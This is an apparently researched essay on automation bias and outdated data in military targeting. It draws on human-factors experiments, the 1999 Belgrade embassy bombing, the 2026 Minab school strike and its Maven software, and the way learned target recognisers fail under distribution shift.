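In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested what happens when experienced people use an aid with a known weakness. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to replan flights around bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the time and fuel. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that stayed within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original.

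In one of the four test flights, the researchers knew that the computer's proposed route was poor, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Pilots know that storms do not always move as forecast, and on a different flight, a pilot sketching his own route moved it farther from a storm for this reason. But on the flight with the poor proposal, pilots who saw the computer's route at the start tended to accept it, even though they had the same sketching tools as the other pilots and could have tested alternatives. Each group had only ten pilots, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

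In a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman, eighteen people did a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, choosing targets and the units to attack them. One aid only organised information, while three others recommended decisions to varying degrees. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When they were right, people decided faster than without them. When the 80 per cent aids were wrong, people's decisions suffered more with aids that recommended a choice than with the one that only organised information. At 60 per cent reliability, both types of aid made decisions worse when they were wrong. Rovira and her colleagues advised designers who could not guarantee a fully reliable recommendation to let users inspect the raw data.

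Cummings reported a similar problem in 2004 in her work on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to targets that had just appeared. When the computer recommended one solution, people tended to accept it without looking for information that contradicted it. She argued that time pressure makes this worse.

A meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on how much of a task to automate. When the system worked, more automation generally improved people's performance and reduced their work. When the system failed, people with more automation performed worse and knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely to appear when an aid went from analysing information to selecting an action. The analysis combined results by their statistical significance, so it does not show how large the harm is in any particular job.

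A change that looks minor on screen can turn analysis into a recommendation. An analyst given a list of buildings with the evidence for each still has to decide which matter. If the program sorts that list by priority for attack, it is recommending targets, and the analyst may never read past the first few entries.

### When the aid's accuracy drops

Following a good aid is usually the right decision, so laziness doesn't explain every missed error. Jatho and Kroll imagine a target recogniser that is right 98 per cent of the time and a trained gunner who is right 88 per cent on the same tests, and ask whether the gunner would question the recogniser in battle. On these figures, he usually shouldn't. If there are only two possible answers and the gunner and recogniser make errors independently, the recogniser is right in 87 per cent of their disagreements.

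Now suppose the enemy changes its camouflage, and the recogniser's accuracy falls to 60 per cent while the gunner's stays the same.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's accuracy | 98% | 60% |
| Gunner's accuracy alone | 88% | 88% |
| Cases in which they disagree | 14% | 42% |
| Disagreements in which the recogniser is right | 87% | 17% |

Deferring to the recogniser raised the gunner's accuracy by ten percentage points before the change but lowered it by 28 afterwards. The example may overstate his unaided accuracy, since new camouflage might fool him too, but it shows how a person can do harm by continuing to do what has always worked.

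Operators who judge the recogniser by their overall experience of it will be slow to notice that it has started to fail. If it was right in 980 of its first 1,000 cases and then in only 12 of the next 20, its overall record has fallen only from 98.0 to 97.3 per cent. Operators can see even this small drop only if they find out which answers were wrong. They would notice sooner if they gave recent cases more weight, but they might then overreact to a short run of bad luck.

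Rapid change also leaves operators less time to look for other evidence. Under time pressure, people tend to stick to one way of solving a problem, even a poor one, and accepting the aid's answer is the quickest way.

Operators often have no independent evidence to check the aid against. Jatho and Kroll point out that an aid may combine data from more sensors than a person can take in, which is often the reason for buying it. The operator then sees only part of what went into the answer and has little basis for rejecting it. An apparent second check may also repeat the first, as when the crew that shot down the Tornado got no reply to an IFF challenge that the computer had already taken into account.

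Errors are even harder to notice in plans and forecasts. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, notes that if a program labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. Nobody can check in advance whether a proposed plan will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was good, since a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have relied on a false pattern. An operator can therefore use such an aid for a long time without learning much about how good it is.

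### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley describes systems between manual control and full, reliable automation as being in a "dangerous middle ground". These systems do most of the work themselves and need a person only at a few critical moments, so that person is out of practice, has only a partial picture of the situation and is probably not expecting trouble. More automation can make the problem worse until the machine is reliable enough to need no help. In 2017 Hawley expected systems such as Patriot to stay in this middle ground for the foreseeable future.

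In his 2007 report, Hawley traces the problem to how engineers divide up the job. He describes how Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, with little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Over about 25 years, the operators' role also gradually changed from working the controls to supervising a computer, but their training still treated an air battle much like setting up the equipment. Crews who had mastered the drills believed they were ready for combat.

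Hawley claims that a poorly trained crew makes a weapon system fully automatic in practice. American rules require "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says that nobody has clearly defined the term and that, in his experience, officials are satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the console. A crew that approves everything the computer recommends produces the same result as automatic mode, only more slowly, and a crew that stops one in 100 wrong engagements does little better.

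A poor crew may be worse than a fully automatic system. The system at least uses its own data correctly, whereas a poor crew can block a correct engagement or, like the crew of USS *Vincennes*, misread correct data and fire.

Hawley admits that he no longer knows what training would be adequate for this role, and says that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. His evidence consists of two shootdowns, a series of field tests and long experience, and does not include a controlled comparison of well-trained and badly trained crews. He acknowledges that some organisations stay reliable in difficult conditions, including air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their staff remain wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Hawley did not think Patriot units met this standard, partly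 because the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

More recent experiments have tested how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail, which were partly hidden. After they answered, most received a recommendation labeled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

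People who knew least about AI changed their answers in about 20 per cent of cases after seeing its advice. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI until they learn more about its limits. The evidence is weaker for people who know a lot about AI, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. A changed answer was also not always a mistake, since about half of the advice was right.

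Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Civilians switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of these trials and cadets in 3.9 per cent. The AI's advice was correct in about half of the trials, so when it was wrong, the rates were about 18 and 8 per cent.

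The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the survey described it as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when the survey described it as still undergoing testing. Civilians switched almost equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues see this as initial evidence that military education can reduce automation bias, but accept that they cannot prove it. The two groups differed in other ways. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent, although the difference in automation bias remained after statistical adjustment for these scores. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

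More importantly, this task does not reproduce the conditions under which automation bias usually grows. Cadets typically finished in about 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong half the time, so they could not build trust in the aid over months of good results, as a Patriot crew might. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, because participants never had to notice something the AI had failed to report.

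### Rejecting a good aid

Operators can also trust an aid too little. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it forecast better than a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

If Jatho and Kroll's gunner sees the 98 per cent accurate recogniser make one foolish error and stops using it, his errors rise from two in 100 cases to 12.

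A crew that sees mostly false alarms because missiles are rare can reasonably learn to doubt the classifier. The crew may keep doubting it when the enemy launches a salvo, so trust learned under old conditions can be too low as well as too high.

Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably misleading, because only about half of the advice was correct and people would have had to reject around nine in ten correct suggestions to reach it. The number of trials in the analysis is also close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were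 confident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI.

The *Vincennes* shootdown has been described as a case of operators rejecting correct output, but the crew misread its data and needed a clearer display more than greater trust in the aid.

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In experiments reported in 2003 by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated detector. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable detector. When the researchers explained why it might make errors, people relied on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

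### Helping people catch errors

The most direct evidence that training helps comes from a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid fail during training, while the others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it were mostly those who had checked least.

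This supports the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and Hawley's view that operators need to practise on hard cases. But he warns that extreme situations are difficult to simulate, and trainers can only include failures they have thought of. Such training may make crews more suspicious in general without teaching them to recognise the next failure.

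Designers can also show users how certain the aid is, or the reasons for its answer, but the results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing an AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people checked facts with help from a model, some of this information did harm. On questions the model got wrong, people who saw its judgement and confidence had about 30 per cent lower odds of answering correctly than people with no help. The odds were more than 50 per cent lower for people who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning, and adding the confidence score made little difference. There was no statistically clear harm when the model showed only its judgement, or when it left its judgement out.

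Operators may miss an aid's errors because they find its reasoning persuasive even when it is wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns military commanders that language models can make up justifications and so lead users to accept bad recommendations. However, in *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the predictions.

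Studies also differ in what they count as over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), help from a model raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study treats the gap between these two gains as a sign of over-reliance, but a fall in accuracy on the questions the model got wrong would be much stronger evidence of harm.

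Confidence scores may also become wrong when conditions change. The Air Force's target recogniser still gave high confidence scores on data from an unfamiliar sensor, so an operator who had learned to check only low-confidence answers would have missed its errors.

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the aid's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other designs, one that made people wait for advice and one that made them ask for it. Together, the three designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation, though they did not eliminate it. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. The aircraft experiments cannot show how much answering first helps, because every participant did it, but some still followed the AI's wrong advice, so it does not fully protect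 people.

If operators answer before seeing the aid's answer, their disagreements with it can also reveal a fall in its accuracy. In the example of the gunner and the recogniser, the two disagree in about three cases out of 20 before the enemy changes its camouflage, and in eight or nine out of 20 afterwards. A supervisor who counted the disagreements could see that something had changed before anyone knew which answers were right. Answering first would be practical for analysts who have hours to study a building, but not for a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile.

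## How does an outdated record lead to a precise strike on the wrong place?

Planners may list a building as a target years before anyone attacks it. This gives analysts plenty of time to catch a mistake, but in that time soldiers can also move out and civilians can move in. If nobody updates the record, a weapon can hit its coordinates exactly and destroy something nobody meant to attack.

### From a building to a set of coordinates

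A deliberate target is one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite pictures. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how this works for Iran. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that has grown over decades.

Much of the information behind American target lists comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says that MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. In 2020 GAO found that the database had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS,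 but the replacement is years behind schedule. Staff now use both systems, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which name the places that forces must not attack, so checking a target against these lists is not a fully independent test. If analysts never learned that a barracks had become a clinic, they would have left the clinic off the no-strike list too.

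Military lawyers examine the target list, and reviewers go over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack, according to Albergotti. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures in detail. The commander may also order target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target. But a reviewer who sees only an old picture and an old description has little reason to ask for further checks.

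Finally, a specialist measures the latitude, longitude and height of a point on the building, and a crew loads these coordinates into the weapon. A Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, navigates with satellite signals, motion sensors and stored data about the ground below. These help it reach the coordinates but don't show what people now use the building for.

### How many records are out of date?

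Suppose a share *r* of sites changes use each year, at random, and nobody has updated the records for *t* years. The share of records that are out of date is then 1 − exp(−*rt*). If 0.5 per cent of sites change use each year and the records are seven years old, about 34 records in 1,000 are out of date.

The 0.5 per cent is an assumption for illustration, not a measured rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

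| Age of records | Wrong per 1,000 if 0.1% change a year | If 0.5% change | If 2% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 7 years | 7 | 34 | 131 |
| 20 years | 20 | 95 | 330 |

A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some American targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Syria had been a low priority until the United States started fighting there. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, intelligence staff began to update several thousand outdated targets there. The work took more than a year even with extra satellite coverage, and a crisis can develop much faster than that.

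The model leaves out many factors. For example, a government may close a whole group of bases at once, so many records can become wrong for the same reason. Many outdated records are also harmless, because a disused barracks may stand empty.

When target records are out of date, better guidance increases the number of wrong places hit and leaves their share of all hits unchanged. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 sites, of which 34 have changed use since they were recorded. If half its weapons hit their coordinates, it strikes 483 correct sites and 17 wrong ones. If 95 per cent hit, it strikes about 918 correct sites and 32 wrong ones. The more accurate weapons hit nearly twice as many correct sites and usually do less damage to nearby buildings and people, but 3.4 per cent of the places they hit are still wrong.

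Reviewers therefore have to catch the errors beforehand. To bring the expected number of outdated targets in that list of 1,000 below one, they would have to find more than 97 per cent of them. Repeating a review helps only if the reviewers look at new evidence. If each of three independent reviews catches half of the outdated records that reach it, only one in eight gets through. But when all three rely on the same old photograph, the second and third may catch no further errors and only update the date on the file.

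### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about 20 other people. George Tenet, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave the official account to a committee of the US House of Representatives that July.

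According to Tenet, the CIA wanted to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. The CIA had the right street address but no coordinates, so an officer estimated the position from three maps, using the numbering on parallel streets. Soldiers use similar methods to find their rough position on land, but Tenet called these methods totally inappropriate for precision targeting. The officer picked a building about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

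Staff then checked several databases for embassies and other protected places near the chosen building. The Chinese had moved their embassy there in 1996, but all the databases still showed it at its old address across the city. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but nobody had given its location to the people who maintained the targeting data. Satellite pictures showed no flag or other marking to identify it.

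One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency's headquarters, though he did not know it was an embassy. He raised his doubts with colleagues in the days before the attack, but they did not remove the target from the list.

The officer's bad estimate, not an outdated record, put the embassy on the target list. A check against several databases should have caught the error, but they all contained the same outdated address.

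The Chinese government rejected this explanation, and some journalists later reported that the attack was deliberate, which the United States denied. The official account deserves some caution because it comes from the CIA, the agency that made the mistake. But it is not very flattering to the CIA, which later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawks hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

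The change of use was visible in satellite pictures. Those from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall separating them to 2013–2016. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, another Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times, is the most detailed account of the strike and reports that the walls and separate entrances were completed by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

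In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official targeting database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating its record. In July 2026 US senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth why the building had "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and what procedure analysts had for reporting such concerns.

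Planning for the war then left little time to find old mistakes. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, according to CNN reporting relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old pictures.

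Centcom planned the attack with the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff plan a strike within one program. The IRGC's navy was a high priority for Centcom, and staff entered the school site into Maven along with other potential targets, under its old classification as an IRGC facility. Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

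The Pentagon also had far fewer people to examine the risk to civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that began in 2022 and included mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. According to Bloomberg, Centcom's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

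The missiles struck while classes were in session. A provincial governor cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) said this was at 10.45 in the morning, an hour after the war began.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175, while Livingstone gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In early April, Minab's prosecutor put the final toll at 156, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg's later figure is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor's itemised count and the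 Airwars count are almost the same, which makes them more convincing than the higher early totals.

### Was AI to blame?

The record had been wrong for years before the strike, and people had failed to correct it. Soon after the strike, many critics suspected that an AI system had mistaken the school for a military building, but no published evidence supports this.

The former military officials and others who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the system is named after, blamed neglect of the targeting profession. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands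 of targets* reports that he called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon investigation attributed more of the failure to AI. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The sources did not know why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

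These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People put the wrong label in the database and left it there. If other people then skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, they made an error of omission, like the students in the cockpit experiment who missed problems when their computer gave no alert. Maven could have worked as Palantir designed it and still made the mistake harder to catch. Whether it had that effect depends on what those staff would have checked without it, and none of the published accounts establishes that.

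The accounts also differ on how much AI contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model that runs inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that Claude is used to scan and summarise documents, but that Maven itself can suggest targets. Neither account links Claude to the school.

AI may have mattered most by letting planners process more targets. Suppose ten reviewers can put in 480 hours between them before an attack. They have almost five hours per target if there are 100 targets, but only 29 minutes if there are 1,000. Faster software does not shorten reviews by itself, but commanders who can produce ten times as many targets may attack ten times as many without hiring more reviewers. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions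 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, the legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) say that the question of whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. The events in Minab support this view, because a system can contribute to a wrongful strike without misidentifying anything.

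### The UN's finding and the unpublished report

In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. It found that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*.

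Anzalone summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. The phrase could mean that the planners knew it was a school, but the findings quoted from the mission's report do not include that claim. A crew can deliberately target a school while believing that the building belongs to the IRGC. Bloomberg quotes the mission as saying that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". An outdated record may explain the strike without excusing it, because the duty to verify exists partly to catch outdated records.

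The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. President Trump has said it may never be possible to determine what happened.

Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published it by late September. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress were considering measures to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still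 not been named.

Almost everything known about the investigation comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame another office, a contractor or the software. The satellite pictures are firmer evidence, since anyone can buy them and check when the wall went up. Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times give fairly consistent accounts of the 2019 remark, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

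### Could software catch outdated records?

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but their reliability is hard to judge because nobody has published how many outdated records they miss or how many accurate ones they wrongly flag.

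Some targeting experts also propose automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. Such a check could be useful even if it made many mistakes. Suppose software examines the 1,000 records in the earlier example and flags 90 per cent of the 34 outdated ones and 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 79 records, of which about 31 would be outdated. Most of the flags would be wrong, but an analyst can look closely at 79 sites much sooner than at 1,000. The software would still miss about three outdated records.

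The case for this kind of check is strong for Minab, where the school was on the map, but weaker for a new clinic that appears in no public source. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, so somebody should look at a flagged site before anyone removes it from the target list. If planners trust the new tools to find every outdated record, they may check even less themselves.

A better detector would also have solved only part of the problem in Minab, because the analyst had already noticed the change in 2019, seven years before the strike. A warning from the new software could go unread in the same way unless it can stop a strike or correct the record in MIDB.

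## What happens to learned target recognition when conditions differ from training?

The target database that covered Minab held an old label that nobody had corrected. A learned target recogniser, a program that finds or names objects in pictures, can fail even when its input is up to date. It learned what missile launchers look like from older photographs, so it can fail on one taken this morning if snow, a new camera or fresh camouflage makes launchers look different.

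### Learning from labelled pictures

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using millions of adjustable weights, to produce one score for each possible label, such as "launcher" or "lorry". A formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100.

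People first have to label the training pictures. One recogniser may need 10,000 of them, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The training program runs each picture through the network, measures the error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The error is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right label, so it is 0.69 at 50 per cent and 0.05 at 95 per cent. Nothing in this procedure makes the network use the target itself, such as a launcher, because any pattern in the picture that helps to predict the label will reduce the error.

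Developers then test the network on pictures that they held back from training, which exposes a network that has only memorised its examples. But developers often split a single collection at random, so the training and test pictures come from the same cameras, places and seasons. A network trained only on desert pictures is then tested only on desert pictures. With 10,000 test pictures and a score of 95 per cent, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point, but that precise figure applies only to pictures like those in the collection. Video can make the score more misleading, because a random split may put one frame in the training set and the nearly identical next frame in the test set.

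Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at a UN disarmament institute, who argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and test a system.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. It takes several forms. For a picture *x* with correct label *y*, *p(x)* describes how often each kind of picture appears, *p(y)* how common each label is, and *p(y|x)* how likely each label is to be correct for a given picture.

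- Covariate shift: *p(x)* changes and *p(y|x)* stays the same. Snow falls, or a drone looks down from a steeper angle. A launcher under snow is still a launcher, but the network has had few such pictures to learn from.
- Label shift: *p(y)* changes and the appearance of each class, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles by about 4,000 to 1, far from the conditions Patriot's designers had planned for.
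- Concept drift: *p(y|x)* changes, so the same picture now has a different right answer. An army might capture enemy tanks and use them itself, or start to fire rockets from ordinary lorries.

Label shift is the easiest to correct, if somebody knows the new mix of objects. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of launchers and lorries gives a picture a 95 per cent chance of being a launcher, which is odds of 19 to 1. If lorries in the field outnumber launchers 99 to 1, the correct odds are 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 per cent. A program can make this correction without retraining the network.

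Covariate shift can show up in unlabelled images, since snow, for example, changes their brightness. Concept drift may not change the images at all. A captured tank looks the same as it did last week, so developers need new labels from people who know who is driving it. Real changes often combine both with a shift in how common each type of target is. A winter offensive could bring snow, a different mix of vehicles and new ways of using them in the same week.

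### Learning the background instead of the target

According to a much-repeated story, researchers trained a program to recognise tanks and found that it had learned to recognise their surroundings instead. *Incident 29*, an entry in a database of AI failures, calls the story potentially apocryphal. Better evidence comes from medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data in three of five comparisons. They could also identify the hospital system that produced an X-ray with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network could improve its score by recognising the hospital.

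Suppose a program has to tell launchers from lorries, and the two are equally common. In its training pictures, 95 per cent of the launchers stand on sand and 95 per cent of the lorries on grass. The vehicle's shape, which is often blurred, identifies it correctly 90 per cent of the time, independently of the ground. The best program for these pictures follows the ground whenever the two cues disagree, because the ground is more reliable. A program that uses only shape scores 90 per cent, while the best program scores 95. The best program's confidence is about 99 per cent when the cues agree and 68 per cent when they disagree, which averages 95 per cent and matches its accuracy.

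If the vehicles then move, the program still follows the ground:

| How often the ground indicates the right label | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 5% | 5% | 72% |

The program that uses only shape would still score 90 per cent in every row, but developers who compared the two programs on held-back pictures would have rejected it.

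### Equal on the test, different in use

In that example, there was a reason for training to favour the ground over shape. If shape and ground predicted the label equally well, many different combinations of weights would achieve the same test score. The random starting weights and the order of the training pictures would help determine which combination the network learned. Researchers call this underspecification because the training data and the test do not specify which of these networks the developers want.

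In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting points. The copies' scores on the ordinary test had a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point, but on pixelated versions of the same pictures it was more than ten times as large. The group also trained several copies of a network to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. These did about equally well on familiar types of camera, but their scores varied much more on a type that was missing from the training data.

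A buyer therefore can't use the ordinary test to choose between such copies, since the one that scores slightly higher than the rest may be the worst in fog. If an army installs the same copy in every vehicle, they all share the result of one random draw.

### Confidence after a shift

Softmax helps to explain why a network can stay confident on pictures unlike any in its training. It turns the network's scores for each label into percentages that depend only on the differences between the scores. If "launcher" scores 11 and "lorry" scores 8, softmax gives the launcher 95 per cent. It gives the same 95 per cent if the scores are −8 and −11, even though neither label fits the picture well. Unless developers add an option for "none of these", the percentages must add up to 100 across labels that may all be wrong.

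In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested how well several kinds of neural network matched their confidence to their accuracy on pictures with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. As the damage increased, accuracy fell and confidence usually matched it less well. One common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by a constant that developers choose using pictures held back from training. It worked well on undamaged pictures but much less well on damaged ones, because developers had chosen the constant using undamaged pictures.

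Ensembles, which average the percentages from separately trained networks, did best in most of these tests. If the networks have learned different cues, their percentages tend to differ on an unfamiliar picture, which lowers the average confidence. But averaging doesn't help if they have all learned to associate launchers with sand. Matthias Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that some newer image classifiers were better calibrated than older ones, and that their calibration worsened less when conditions differed from training.

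The US Air Force's experimental missile recogniser is the best-known military example of misplaced confidence. According to Major General Simpson, its accuracy was 25 per cent in a test with data from a second sensor. The 90 per cent sometimes quoted as its earlier accuracy was the program's confidence in its own answers. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original sensor, so the size of the fall is unknown. Military Times dates the experiment to 2021 and says instead that the 25 per cent came from "real conditions".

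According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson found the program's overconfidence more worrying than its low accuracy. He said the algorithm was not at fault, "because we fed it the wrong training data." That is fair, but training on pictures from the second sensor would have prepared the program only for that sensor, and a third could have caused the same problem.

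### Maven in desert, jungle and snow

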